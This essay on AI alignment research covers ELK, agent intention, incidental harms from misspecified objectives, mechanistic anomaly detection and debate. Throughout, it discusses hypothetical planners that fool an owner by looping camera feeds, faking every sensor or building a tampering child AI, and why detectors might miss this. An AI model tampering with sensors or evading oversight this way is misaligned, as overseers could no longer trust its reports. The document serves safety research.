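*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for AI systems much like the counterfactual test does, but changes the alternative instead of the plan. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he could get the money without it, but he would still have a reason to start it if the car were certain to burn anyway. So he intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

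Suppose the feed in the vault would loop even if the planner did nothing. Doing nothing would then score 0.98, so the loop is the reason for the plan. If the theft were certain instead, doing nothing would still score 0.02, so the theft is not the reason. Both results agree with the table. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its model, the outcome lies on a causal chain from its decision to something it values. The neighbors' injuries lie on no such chain unless they could affect the picture, perhaps because an ambulance's lights would show up on camera.

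What counts as intended depends on the variables in the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back to the main one, but a man standing on it will stop the trolley if it hits him. The person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single variable appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

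In the fake diamond case, a predictor could likewise use one variable for the whole swap or separate variables for the replica and the diamond. With one variable, it can't work out that the replica is on the pedestal without also working out that the diamond is gone, but with separate variables it can. An engineer who applies the counterfactual test from outside will get the same scores for both predictors, so the test doesn't show whether the predictor has computed a theft that a reporter could report.

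The result also depends on which alternative the choice is compared with. In another of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. He chose it over not working partly for the money, but the money played no part in his choosing it over the other job. Similarly, the planner chose the looped feed over doing nothing because of the feed's false picture, but that picture gave the feed no advantage over bolting the doors.

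Ward and colleagues also turned their definition into a behavioral test, in which observers bring about an outcome themselves and see whether the agent changes course. They applied this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. An agent trained on such levels kept running right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin.

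The behavioral test needs no access to the agent's internal model, but it can give wrong results. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, because it stopped once the user claimed to know. GPT-4 more likely refused because the user had now mentioned the explosive in English. The vault is a further obstacle, since an engineer has to think of a harm before arranging it.

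### Side effects that a search produces reliably

In the table, the harms people would mind most, the theft and the neighbors' injuries, are both incidental. If serious harms are often incidental, the selection argument offers little protection even if it is correct.

Incidental harms need not be rare, even though nothing in the search favors injured neighbors the way it favors convincing fakes. Neighbors would be injured only at the rate expected by chance if the things the score leaves out were independent of the things it includes, but the two often compete for the same resources.

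*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. The world has *L* attributes that people care about, and more of each is better. A constraint limits how much of them the world can have at once, and each attribute has a minimum. People give an AI system an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. The system then keeps changing the world to do better on that objective.

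They prove that if the process settles down to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could do better by lowering it a little and using the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the system maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 on each of these and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In a simulation of the example, overall value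 rose at first and then fell as the system continued to optimize.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that ending at the minimum isn't always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any objective that omits an attribute eventually drives overall value below any given level. The main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. The result doesn't depend on which optimization method the system uses.

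Suppose the vault shares a 100-kilowatt power supply with the clinic down the street, and the vault's doors hold slightly better the more power they get. The best plan scores 0.97 if the doors get 60 kilowatts and 0.98 if they get all 100. A planner that searches widely enough takes all 100, and the clinic loses power. This harm is incidental by the counterfactual test, because the score would be the same if the clinic had its own generator. But the harm is systematic, since the planner would do the same every night.

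To score these plans, the predictor has to represent that extra power helps the doors and that the supply is limited to 100 kilowatts, but not who else was using the power. A broad predictor might represent the clinic anyway, and a reporter could then mention it, but the planner's choice gives no reason to expect this. So a plan can be heavily optimized and do the same harm every time without any part of the planner having computed that harm.

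The theorems cover only attributes that compete with the objective, and only a search that continues to the limit, so they don't imply that every side effect is systematic. Injuring the neighbors doesn't help operate the doors, so the model gives no reason to expect it. But if a filter that kept the gas inside would draw power from the doors, the planner would have a reason to leave it off, and the injuries would be as systematic as the darkness in the clinic.

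One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that doing better on its objective would mean doing better overall. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Another remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. With a suitable choice of attributes, this guarantees improvement, provided that the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. However, their model assumes that people can see the true state of the world each time they revise the objective, whereas the owner of the SmartVault sees only a video.

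A more modest measure is to search less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of a badly specified objective. In the clinic example, a planner that stopped at the first plan to score 0.97 might leave the clinic its 40 kilowatts and score 0.01 lower.

Finally, a planner may choose a plan because the predictor left out a harm, which is a case of planner overfitting. Suppose that sending all 100 kilowatts to the doors sets fire to the wiring, but the predictor doesn't model this. If it did, it would predict smoke on camera and the plan would score badly. The high score is therefore evidence that the predictor did not compute the harm. Ward and colleagues' definition fits this case, since they prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that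 outcome in its own model of the world.

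## What counts as computing or representing a fact

Ward and colleagues' theorem concerns an agent's own model of the world, and such a model can contain a fact in more than one way. According to the Representation premise, a computation that varies correctly with a fact has computed that fact. Whether this is true depends on what it takes to compute a fact, and four conditions are worth keeping apart:

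- Entailment: the fact follows from what the model holds.
- Decodability: a modest calculation can recover the fact from the model's internal state.
- Variable: an internal variable stands for the fact.
- Use: that variable helps to cause the output.

A model that meets the last two conditions has an explicit representation of the fact. But each condition can hold while the next one fails.

A fact can follow from the information a model stores and still be infeasible to compute. Christiano and colleagues mention that recovering the original text of an encrypted message would be prohibitively hard for an AI system that had observed it. Suppose the vault's camera films a robber's phone showing an encrypted message that gives the planned hour of the robbery. The predictor may store every symbol, and only one text may fit them, but nobody could feasibly extract the hour from the predictor's state.

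A fact can also be easy to decode even if no variable stands for it. In another of their examples, a translator determines whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. One might identify the object now on the pedestal, and the other the object the owner put there in the morning. Comparing them shows whether the original diamond is still in place, but the predictor needn't store the result anywhere.

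Finally, a variable can stand for a fact without affecting the output in question. A predictor that also forecasts a hidden camera's video may have a variable for what is on the pedestal. When the feed is looped, this variable affects the forecast for the hidden camera but not the video that the planner scores. If an engineer changed its value from "empty" to "diamond", the score would stay at 0.98.

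The boundaries between these conditions are not sharp, because what can be decoded depends on the decoder's computing power. A decoder with unlimited power could recover everything that follows from the model's state, so decodability would be the same as entailment. If the decoder could only read off a single number, it would find little except facts that already had their own variables. A neural network has no labeled variables, so the difference between reading a fact off and working it out is a matter of degree.

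It is also hard to say what a variable stands for. Christiano and colleagues imagine researchers who find a neuron that seems to represent whether there is a diamond in the room. It might instead represent whether a person would think so, and the two agree whenever nobody tampers with anything. The researchers might be able to rule this out by studying how the neuron relates to others. *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of online notes, treats this problem of ascribing meaning as central to ELK. Christiano and colleagues have no precise account of it either. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables correspond to reality in some way, that a person's concepts do too, and that a translator combines the two correspondences.

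### Criteria for saying that a model knew

Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowledge help to decide whether a model that gave one answer to a question knew a better one. Several of the criteria refer to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The predictor's loss is low when its predicted video matches what the camera later shows.

| Criterion, in brief | Does choosing a plan for its score ensure it? |
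|---|---|
| The question is about something definite in the world | No |
| The two answers are very different | No |
| People roughly understand how the fact affects what they observe | No |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words | No |
| The best prediction depends on the fact | Usually, if the plan exploits the harm |
| Some feature of the computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is what lowers the loss | No |
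| On this input, the model does much better than it would have if the fact were otherwise, because of that same feature | Only the first part, and only if the predicted video is right |

The first four rows concern the question and the language people ask it in. The owner's question about whether the picture comes from the room is definite enough, but that has nothing to do with how the planner chose the plan. A predictor trained only on footage and actuator commands could help select excellent plans without ever having encountered the word "diamond."

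The counterfactual test comes close to measuring whether the best prediction depends on the fact, though the plan with two hacks is again an exception. The model has done well on this particular input only if its prediction is also right. A high score doesn't ensure that, because in planner overfitting the score and the loss are both high.

The most demanding criterion concerns a feature of the computation. "Robustly" means that the feature must correlate with the fact across a range of cases, and the choice of one plan on one night provides only one case. The correlation must also be the reason for the lower loss. Suppose plans that tamper with the camera tend to be long, and the predictor stores each plan's length to work out what time the clock on the wall will show. The stored length correlates with tampering, and it improves the predictions by getting the clock right. It would improve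 them just as much if tampering plans were short, so the correlation with tampering is not the reason for the lower loss.

Engineers could test whether a feature is the right sort by altering it inside the predictor and seeing which predictions get worse. If they altered the stored length, the predictor would get the clock wrong. If they altered a variable for the source of the picture, the predictor would show the room when it should show the recording, or the reverse. Only the second result would suggest that the predictor uses information about the replay.

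Elsewhere, Christiano and colleagues come closer to the Representation premise. They write that a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while claiming that the event did not occur. They present this as likely, not as something that follows from the prediction's accuracy. They don't regard their criteria as necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model might meet all of them without really knowing the fact. They also say that they don't know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary case.

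They also don't specify what counts as a feature. It could be a single variable, a relation between two variables, or a pattern spread over thousands. If patterns count, a model can meet this criterion for a fact even when no single variable corresponds to that fact.

### Gliders

In the Game of Life, for example, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears after four steps, shifted one square to the right and one square down. An onlooker sees a small object moving diagonally across the grid.

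The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who don't know these rules and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B. Each sensor reports whether one particular cell is alive. The two cells lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B. In the Center's illustrative figures, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this sequence on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels between the sensors and call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five live cells.

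The scientists then train a model to predict the readings. Suppose the trained model fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what happens at the two sensors. It reproduces the surprising frequency of the sequence because gliders form in its grid and some pass through both sensors. The model has a variable for every cell but none for gliders.

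The starting grid and the rules determine whether a glider will pass from A to B. Before the model has run the steps, finding this out would require much of the same computation, because debris elsewhere on the grid might get in the way. Afterward, anyone who knows the pattern can find the five cells at A and follow them to B. The prediction also depends on those cells. If an engineer switched them off halfway between the sensors, B would normally not fire on schedule.

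The pattern therefore seems to meet the criterion about a feature of the computation. It correlates with gliders because a glider consists of that pattern, and the model predicts B's readings better because it gets the pattern right. By this standard the model represents gliders, although only implicitly. This supports the Representation premise, because the missing variable matters less than it first seems.

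People need the concept of a glider to explain the sequence without simulating every cell. The Alignment Research Center first tries a calculation that treats all cells as independent. The estimated share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two, but nothing in this calculation connects A with B. It then adds that about 0.004% of locations in the starting grid will contain a glider by chance, that the space ahead of a glider is usually empty, and that a glider on the right diagonal will set off both sensors. The resulting rate of about 0.004% is 40 times what coincidence would produce, but less than half of what the scientists observed. The model gets the right frequency without any such argument, by applying the same rules to every cell.

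The model also never needs a rule for what counts as one glider. Suppose a glider passes A and crashes into debris, and another glider immediately forms nearby and continues to B. The sensors fire exactly as usual, but the Center wouldn't want to attribute the sequence to a glider traveling from A to B. It would hope to make that attribution if special machinery had cleared the debris out of a single glider's way. The model computes every cell in both cases, but the people asking have to supply the rule for tracing an object through time.

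The same is true of the diamond. Two rooms could match atom for atom at midnight even if the original diamond was removed from one of them at eleven and replaced with an exact copy. To tell the rooms apart, a decoder would need the predictor's output for the whole evening and a rule that an exact copy doesn't count as the original.

### What it costs to translate

Looking for a five-cell object is easy, but larger objects take more work. Christiano and colleagues compare what translating requires with what simulating a person requires in their Game of Life example, where people see only the number of live cells in each block of a million. A person in that world thinks in terms of objects that behave in simple ways. For instance, one type of object has five cells and moves diagonally, and an active region emits one on 2% of steps.

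To answer a question about an object, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. The length of the pattern's description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only people's ideas about how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that these grow more slowly. A person might still think of a spaceship of 10,000 cells as a thing that moves in a straight line at a fixed speed.

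Running time follows the same pattern. The translator has to compare every cell of the object with the grid, while the simulator works with the counts that people see. Christiano and colleagues assume that these counts become coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's. For large enough objects, the translator could be both longer to write down and slower to run than the simulator.

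These comparisons rest on assumptions about one artificial world, and Christiano and colleagues conclude only that such a case is possible. But in that case the predictor would contain all the information needed for a correct answer, its forecasts would depend on that information, and a training method that favored short or fast reporters would still select the human simulator. So even if the selection argument established that the information is there, the owner might not get it.

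### A diamond variable with a new use

Having a variable for the diamond doesn't guarantee a correct answer about it either. *Is ELK enough?*, an online post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan that permanently tampers with every sensor, so that the sensors show what they would have shown if the vault had taken no action. The post calls this "going into the matrix."

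As with the looped feed, the predictor no longer needs to keep track of the real diamond. The readings depend instead on a simulated diamond, which behaves just as the real one would have if the vault had done nothing. To avoid adding a variable, the predictor could reuse its existing diamond variable for the simulated diamond. A translator that looked up this variable would then answer that the diamond was in the vault, even if a robber had carried it away.

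On ordinary nights the variable stands for the real diamond and helps to cause the predicted video. After the tampering it still helps to cause the video, but it stands for something else. Its correlation with the diamond held throughout training but fails on exactly the kind of plan that worries the owner. The post doesn't claim that such predictors are likely, but they would be accurate and somewhat more efficient, so a method meant to work in the worst case has to handle them.

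The post's reply is that reusing the variable gives correct predictions only if the sensors will go on showing the simulation, so the predictor must still represent the fact that it has entered the simulation. The owner should therefore ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, and a translator could answer that correctly.

One way to test the reply is to imagine a predictor that uses the same shortcut for every plan that leaves the picture looking as though the vault had done nothing. The shortcut would cover a plan that enters the simulation, but also a harmless plan that flips a disconnected switch, so its use would not be a sign of tampering. But suppose the next command in each plan turns off the lights. The picture goes dark after the harmless plan, while in the simulation the lights stay on. To predict both outcomes correctly, the predictor has to retain some information that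 distinguishes the two plans. The reply is therefore convincing for a predictor that is right about many possible continuations of a plan, but much less so for one that has been right about a single video.

In the post's second, harder example, the plan builds a child AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the child AI will do, but it can work out that the sensors will show the same thing as if the vault had taken no action. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can predict the result. The predictor may never compute whether the child AI tampers with anything, so even the question about tampering could get a reassuring answer. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

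If the child AI does tamper with the sensors and the picture looks good only for that reason, the tampering is an exploited harm. Yet the predictor predicted the picture correctly from a general expectation about what the child AI would achieve. It computed something that should alarm the owner, but it didn't compute the harm. In both examples, some question would expose the plan. The author worries that there may be many more such cases, each requiring a question the owner hasn't thought of.

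### Unfamiliar knowledge and unfinished inference

A defender of the selection argument can reply that this standard is too strict. If the predictor stored the position of every atom in the vault, it would be odd to say it didn't know where the diamond was just because it had no separate variable for the diamond. People know many things this way. Someone who knows that the third of the month is a Monday also knows that the tenth is, even if the question has never come up. Requiring a separate variable would make knowledge depend on how a model happens to store its information, which doesn't matter to an owner who can get the answer out either way.

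Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, while the people questioning it attribute flu to miasma. If ten guests fall ill at a party, and these people can explain such a pattern only by miasma, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern. They wouldn't want it to say so if a terrorist had poisoned the guests. They think miasma is too vague a concept to make a good test case, but the example shows how a model could give useful answers in terms it doesn't use in its own reasoning.

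The opposing case is that a model can't know everything that follows from the information it holds. Otherwise anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know the best opening move, and the predictor would know the text of the robber's encrypted message. In both cases, nobody has done the work needed to reach the answer. If a decoder does that work, it may deserve the credit. In the extreme case, a decoder could copy the list of actions from the predictor's memory and run its own complete simulation of the building. It would answer correctly even if the rest of the predictor's state were random numbers. Christiano and colleagues also warn that when the translation is more complex than the predictor, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that people are looking for.

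The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a missing variable can mean two different things. In the glider example, the model has done all the calculation and a decoder only has to recognize a pattern in the result, so it is reasonable to say that the model knows about the glider. When a looped feed hides a theft, the predictor may have stopped calculating what happens in the room. It is much less reasonable to say that the predictor knows about the theft, unless little calculation remains, as when the robber is already holding the diamond when the loop begins.

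The owner doesn't need a strict line between facts the planner computed and facts that a short further calculation would give. A reporter that finished such a calculation would be as welcome as one that only translated, and the amount it could add is limited because the whole system must take about as long to run as before. The selection argument does need a strict line, because its evidence for what the planner computed is the plan that the planner chose. A calculation that was never carried out can't have affected the plan's score, so the choice of plan is no evidence about what the result would have been.

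The predictor with many direct rules, each linking a pattern of commands to a patch of the image, is harder to classify. It has finished its calculation, and its output varies correctly with the replay. A decoder could detect the replay from which rules were used, provided it had a list of the rules that apply when the picture comes from a recording. If the same few rules were used in every replay, they would form a pattern much like the glider's five cells. But if the list had to cover thousands of unrelated rules, it would contain most of the information that these commands replace the picture, and whoever compiled it would have had to learn that from somewhere other than the predictor.

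## Whether two causes of the same prediction can always be told apart

It might be enough for the owner to learn how the predictor produces a reassuring picture on nights when the diamond really is safe, and to reject any plan whose picture it produces in some other way. The owner may then not need a list of the rules that apply during a replay. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The method tests whether a good-looking prediction has its usual cause. This does not require anything in the predictor to stand for tampering, so the method does not need the Representation premise. It does assume that an unusual cause leaves a difference inside the predictor, and that someone can detect this difference in a reasonable amount of time.

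### The usual reason for a diamond on screen

The owner first collects situations in which the predictor predicts a diamond on screen and the diamond actually stays in the vault. An algorithm then looks for an explanation of why the predictor predicts a diamond so often in these situations. When the planner proposes a new plan and the predictor again predicts a diamond on screen, the algorithm checks how much of the new prediction that explanation accounts for. If it accounts for too little, the planner discards the plan.

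The explanation has to be about the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the inputs it receives. For example, the predictor might predict a diamond because it computes the light that the diamond reflects into the lens, an explanation that fails for a looped feed. Saying that the predictor predicts a diamond because training made it accurate and the camera will show one wouldn't distinguish a real diamond from a looped feed, because it is true of both.

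A real predictor probably has many reasons for predicting a diamond, and the owner's collection may include a few cases of tampering. ARC's proposed rule allows for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reassuring predictions in the collection have three causes: no robber comes (70%), the bolted doors keep a robber out (29.9%), or the feed is looped (0.1%). The owner can't tell which causes are bad but is confident that bad ones account for at most 0.5% of the cases. Any set of causes that covers at least 99.5% of the cases might therefore be the complete set of good ones.

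For each new plan, the algorithm looks for a set of causes that covers at least 99.5% of the collection but fails to explain the new picture. If the plan loops the feed, the first two causes form such a set, since they cover 99.9%, and the planner rejects the plan even though nobody has labeled looping the feed as tampering. If the plan bolts the doors, there is no such set, because without the doors the other causes cover only 70.1%.

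The rule also rejects good plans whose causes are rare. If a guard dog had accounted for 0.3% of the cases, the planner could never use the dog. ARC considers these false alarms manageable, because the owner can clean up the collection and lower the threshold. It worries more about good plans that work in a new way. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the collected situations, a defense against a robber would be as unfamiliar as a replay, and the planner would reject both.

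David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes an extreme case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI's own swarm shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. He doubts that any boundary could classify this as the usual reason and still classify tampering as unusual. He expects false alarms even when a robber merely brings a different kind of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases.

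ARC suggests using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On ordinary nights the two readings agree because both depend on the diamond, and they agree for the same reason when a new defense keeps the diamond in place. If a robber tampers with both sensors, he has to fake each reading, and they agree only because he coordinated the fakes. The algorithm therefore looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little of their agreement as possible. In the robber's case, it can explain each reading by the tampering and leave the agreement unexplained, which raises the alarm. With the new defense, any explanation of the readings has to include the diamond's safety, which also explains why they agree.

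A replica of the right weight might defeat this remedy, since both readings would again depend on a single object on the pedestal. The algorithm would detect the replica only if the predictor normally based its predictions on that particular diamond, rather than on any object that looks and weighs the same. ARC also had no adequate definition of an explanation when it proposed the method, so nobody could run it on an actual predictor.

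### Numbers that pass for primes

Even with a good definition of an explanation, the method fails if no practical algorithm can tell the two causes apart. Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano draws on number theory for his best example of how this might happen.

The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a number *n* is prime. It raises a smaller number *a*, called the base, to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Primes always pass, and most composite numbers fail for most bases. For example, 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, so 9 fails with base 2.

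A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass with every base. Under Korselt's criterion, a composite number *n* is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for every prime *p* that divides *n*. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It meets the criterion because its prime factors are distinct and 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

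To see why this makes 561 pass, take its factor 11. If *a* is not a multiple of 11, then *a*¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. So does *a*⁵⁶⁰, which is the product of 56 copies of *a*¹⁰, and *a*⁵⁶¹ therefore leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *a* is a multiple of 11, both remainders are zero. The same argument works for the factors 3 and 17, so 561 divides *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* and passes.

A prime meets the condition on *p* − 1 trivially, because its only prime divisor is itself. A Carmichael number meets it through what Christiano calls "a bunch of favorable coincidences." He compares primes to scenes that look good because they are good, and Carmichael numbers to scenes that look good because of tampering. An AI asked to find a large prime with some extra property may find a Carmichael number instead if it relies on the Fermat test. This is likely if the property is rare among primes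 but common among composites.

### A search among sums of two cubes

The extra property could even rule out primes altogether. Suppose a planner looks for a number above 2 that is the sum of two positive cubes and passes the Fermat test. Such a number is never prime, because

*a*³ + *b*³ = (*a* + *b*)(*a*² − *ab* + *b*²),

and both factors are greater than 1 unless *a* and *b* are both 1. (Here *a* and *b* are the numbers being cubed, not bases for the test.) The proposer goes through the sums in increasing order, starting with 9, 16, 28 and 35, and the planner accepts the first one that passes.

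| Bases used in the test | Sums rejected first | First sum to pass | As cubes | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 18 | 341 | 5³ + 6³ | 11 × 31 |
| Every base | 59 | 1729 | 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ | 7 × 13 × 19 |

The first result is easy to check. Since 2¹⁰ is 1024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 341. So does 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴. Then 2³⁴¹ leaves 2, so 341 passes the test with base 2. It fails with base 3, because 3³⁴¹ leaves 168 instead of 3. It passes with only 121 of the 341 bases from 0 to 340, so the chance that it passes with all of twenty randomly chosen bases is about one in a billion.

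Testing more bases doesn't help with 1729, because 1728 is divisible by 6, 12 and 18. The two smaller Carmichael numbers, 561 and 1105, aren't sums of two positive cubes, so 1729 is the first one the planner can find.

The program cubed numbers, added them, took remainders and compared them, but no step of this search computed that 1729 is composite. Yet the proposer had the numbers 1 and 12, whose sum, 13, is a factor of 1729. A reporter that could read the proposer's state would need only one addition to find this factor. It would have more work to do if it received only 1729 and the test's verdict.

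This complicates the selection argument. All the candidates are composite, so the ones that pass with every base are exactly those that meet Korselt's criterion. The score therefore correlates perfectly with the coincidence that makes a composite number look prime, and the planner picks 1729 because of that coincidence. But primes also pass with every base, so even if taking remainders for every base counts as checking the criterion, the search computed only what Carmichael numbers have in common with primes.

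The test's intermediate steps may still contain the missing evidence. One common way to compute the remainder when 2¹⁷²⁹ is divided by 1729 is to go through the exponents 1, 3, 6, 13, 27, 54, 108, 216, 432, 864 and 1729, doubling each time and adding 1 where needed. The remainder is 1065 at exponent 54 and 1 at exponent 108, so 1065² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 1729 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 1728, so 1729 is not prime.

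The Fermat test computes 1065 along the way and discards it. The Rabin-Miller test, one of two stronger tests Christiano describes, checks for such numbers and identifies composites with reasonably high probability. As with the gliders, someone who knows the pattern can find it in a calculation the program has already finished.

### If no efficient test exists

An addition, or a look at an intermediate result, is enough to show that 1729 isn't prime, so the planner only failed to draw an easy inference. Christiano worries about a case in which nobody can draw the inference in a reasonable time. It might have turned out that the Fermat test was quick but no quick procedure could separate primes from Carmichael numbers. If some predictors were like that, a planner could find plans that look good because of tampering, and no efficient algorithm could identify them.

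ARC's main hope is that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms behind the same prediction can be told apart efficiently. Christiano says he doesn't know of a counterexample, meaning a function that can output 1 through either of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell which was responsible. The Fermat test comes closest, but good primality tests exist. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a program's output without leaving any detectable sign.

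He gives more weight to the reasons for doubt. The conjecture covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks, and most claims that sweeping are false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence when "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition. Researchers who want to believe the conjecture could dismiss any apparent counterexample by deciding that its mechanisms weren't distinct.

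Other examples from mathematics show that a program can respond to a structure without making it explicit. When 341 fails with base 3, that proves it is not prime without revealing its factors. Christiano also mentions determinants. Suppose a square table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number wherever the worker can do the job and zero elsewhere. The determinant is zero if there is no way to give every worker a different job, and almost certainly nonzero if there is. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly without producing an assignment.

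An efficient test might also exist but be hard to find. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when, according to Christiano, they found a good way to catch Carmichael numbers. Training might find a predictor like the Fermat test without finding the better test that would expose its mistakes. Christiano would be more optimistic if an automatic procedure, with a description shorter than the test itself, could turn the Fermat test into a stronger one, for example by specifying which of its parts to randomize. But that procedure would have to produce, without any facts about numbers, something that took mathematicians a very long time to discover.

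He guesses "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The conjecture could fail because of some exotic computation even if cameras and diamonds are easy to deal with, so his guess doesn't imply an 80% chance that tampering is undetectable.

If tampering turned out to be indistinguishable, the problem would affect more than anomaly detection. Methods for eliciting latent knowledge try to make honest answers score well in training, but training can't produce a reporter that does something no efficient algorithm can do. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, would face the same limit, since understanding a predictor can't provide a test if none exists. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, would also fail if the best plans came from such a predictor,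 because neither debater could tell which plans involved tampering. Christiano adds that debate might then produce systems that are less capable but not dangerous, although developers might abandon it because of the lower capability.

One could reply that this would not be an alignment failure, because the predictor would in some sense not know whether the diamond was safe and couldn't answer honestly even if it tried. Christiano accepts this description but thinks people should prevent the outcome whatever they call it, since a competent AI would still be taking creative actions that remove humans from power. He could imagine excusing such a case if "knowledge" had a clear definition, as he might if an AI blundered into a nuclear war just as an equally competent human would. But as long as the word is vague, he thinks the excuse makes it too easy to dismiss any failure people don't understand.

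His reply is a good reason to worry about such systems. But in his case the search exploits tampering that nothing in the system can recognize, so he concedes the point that matters to the selection argument.

### Other ways to catch tampering

Any method that still worked would have to use some feature of tampering other than its unusual cause. Christiano's simplest suggestion is to make tampering harder than the task itself, by installing many different sensors and having people and AI systems search for weaknesses in them. The sensors would only have to leave enough evidence for a cautious judge to see that something might be wrong, even if they didn't show what really happened. But if a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a data center, anyone who took over the data center could rewrite the reading. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on a balance of physical power against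 AI systems that would tamper if they could.

He also suggests checking that an AI understands its surroundings well enough that cases like the Fermat test don't arise. Primality has little internal structure to follow, but a robbery unfolds step by step, and a predictor that works through those steps may have to represent where the picture comes from. Another idea, detecting when a system is trying to tamper, depends on what the proposer can distinguish.

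Matolcsi describes another proposal from ARC, which relies on half-finished tampering tending to look wrong. Suppose a plan fakes the pictures from two cameras. If an engineer deletes the commands that fake the second picture, the predictor should show a diamond on one camera and an empty pedestal on the other. If the engineer deletes half of an honest plan, perhaps including the command that locks the door, the robber may get the diamond, but both cameras will then show an empty pedestal.

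Matolcsi likes the idea but has several doubts. Trying every deletion takes exponential time, and a plan with just 40 commands has about 1.1 trillion subsets, although he expects a cleverer search could be fast enough. A plan that hires people to tamper with the cameras may not have a half-finished version, because they either do the job or don't. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that these people will fake the second picture. He never understood how that would work for honest plans, whose explanations also depend on facts such as the strength of gravity.

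An honest plan can also fail the check if the robber tampers with a camera. Suppose the AI protects both the diamond and the two cameras. If an engineer deletes the commands that protect one camera, the robber can fake that camera's picture while the other shows the real scene, so the honest plan looks like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

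Debate has a related problem even when the debaters know the right answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people acted as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. The honest debater says it is composite and offers a proof based on a primality test. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and therefore has no prime factors at all. One of the two claims about *X* must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

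The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere. Checking a few steps rarely helps. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

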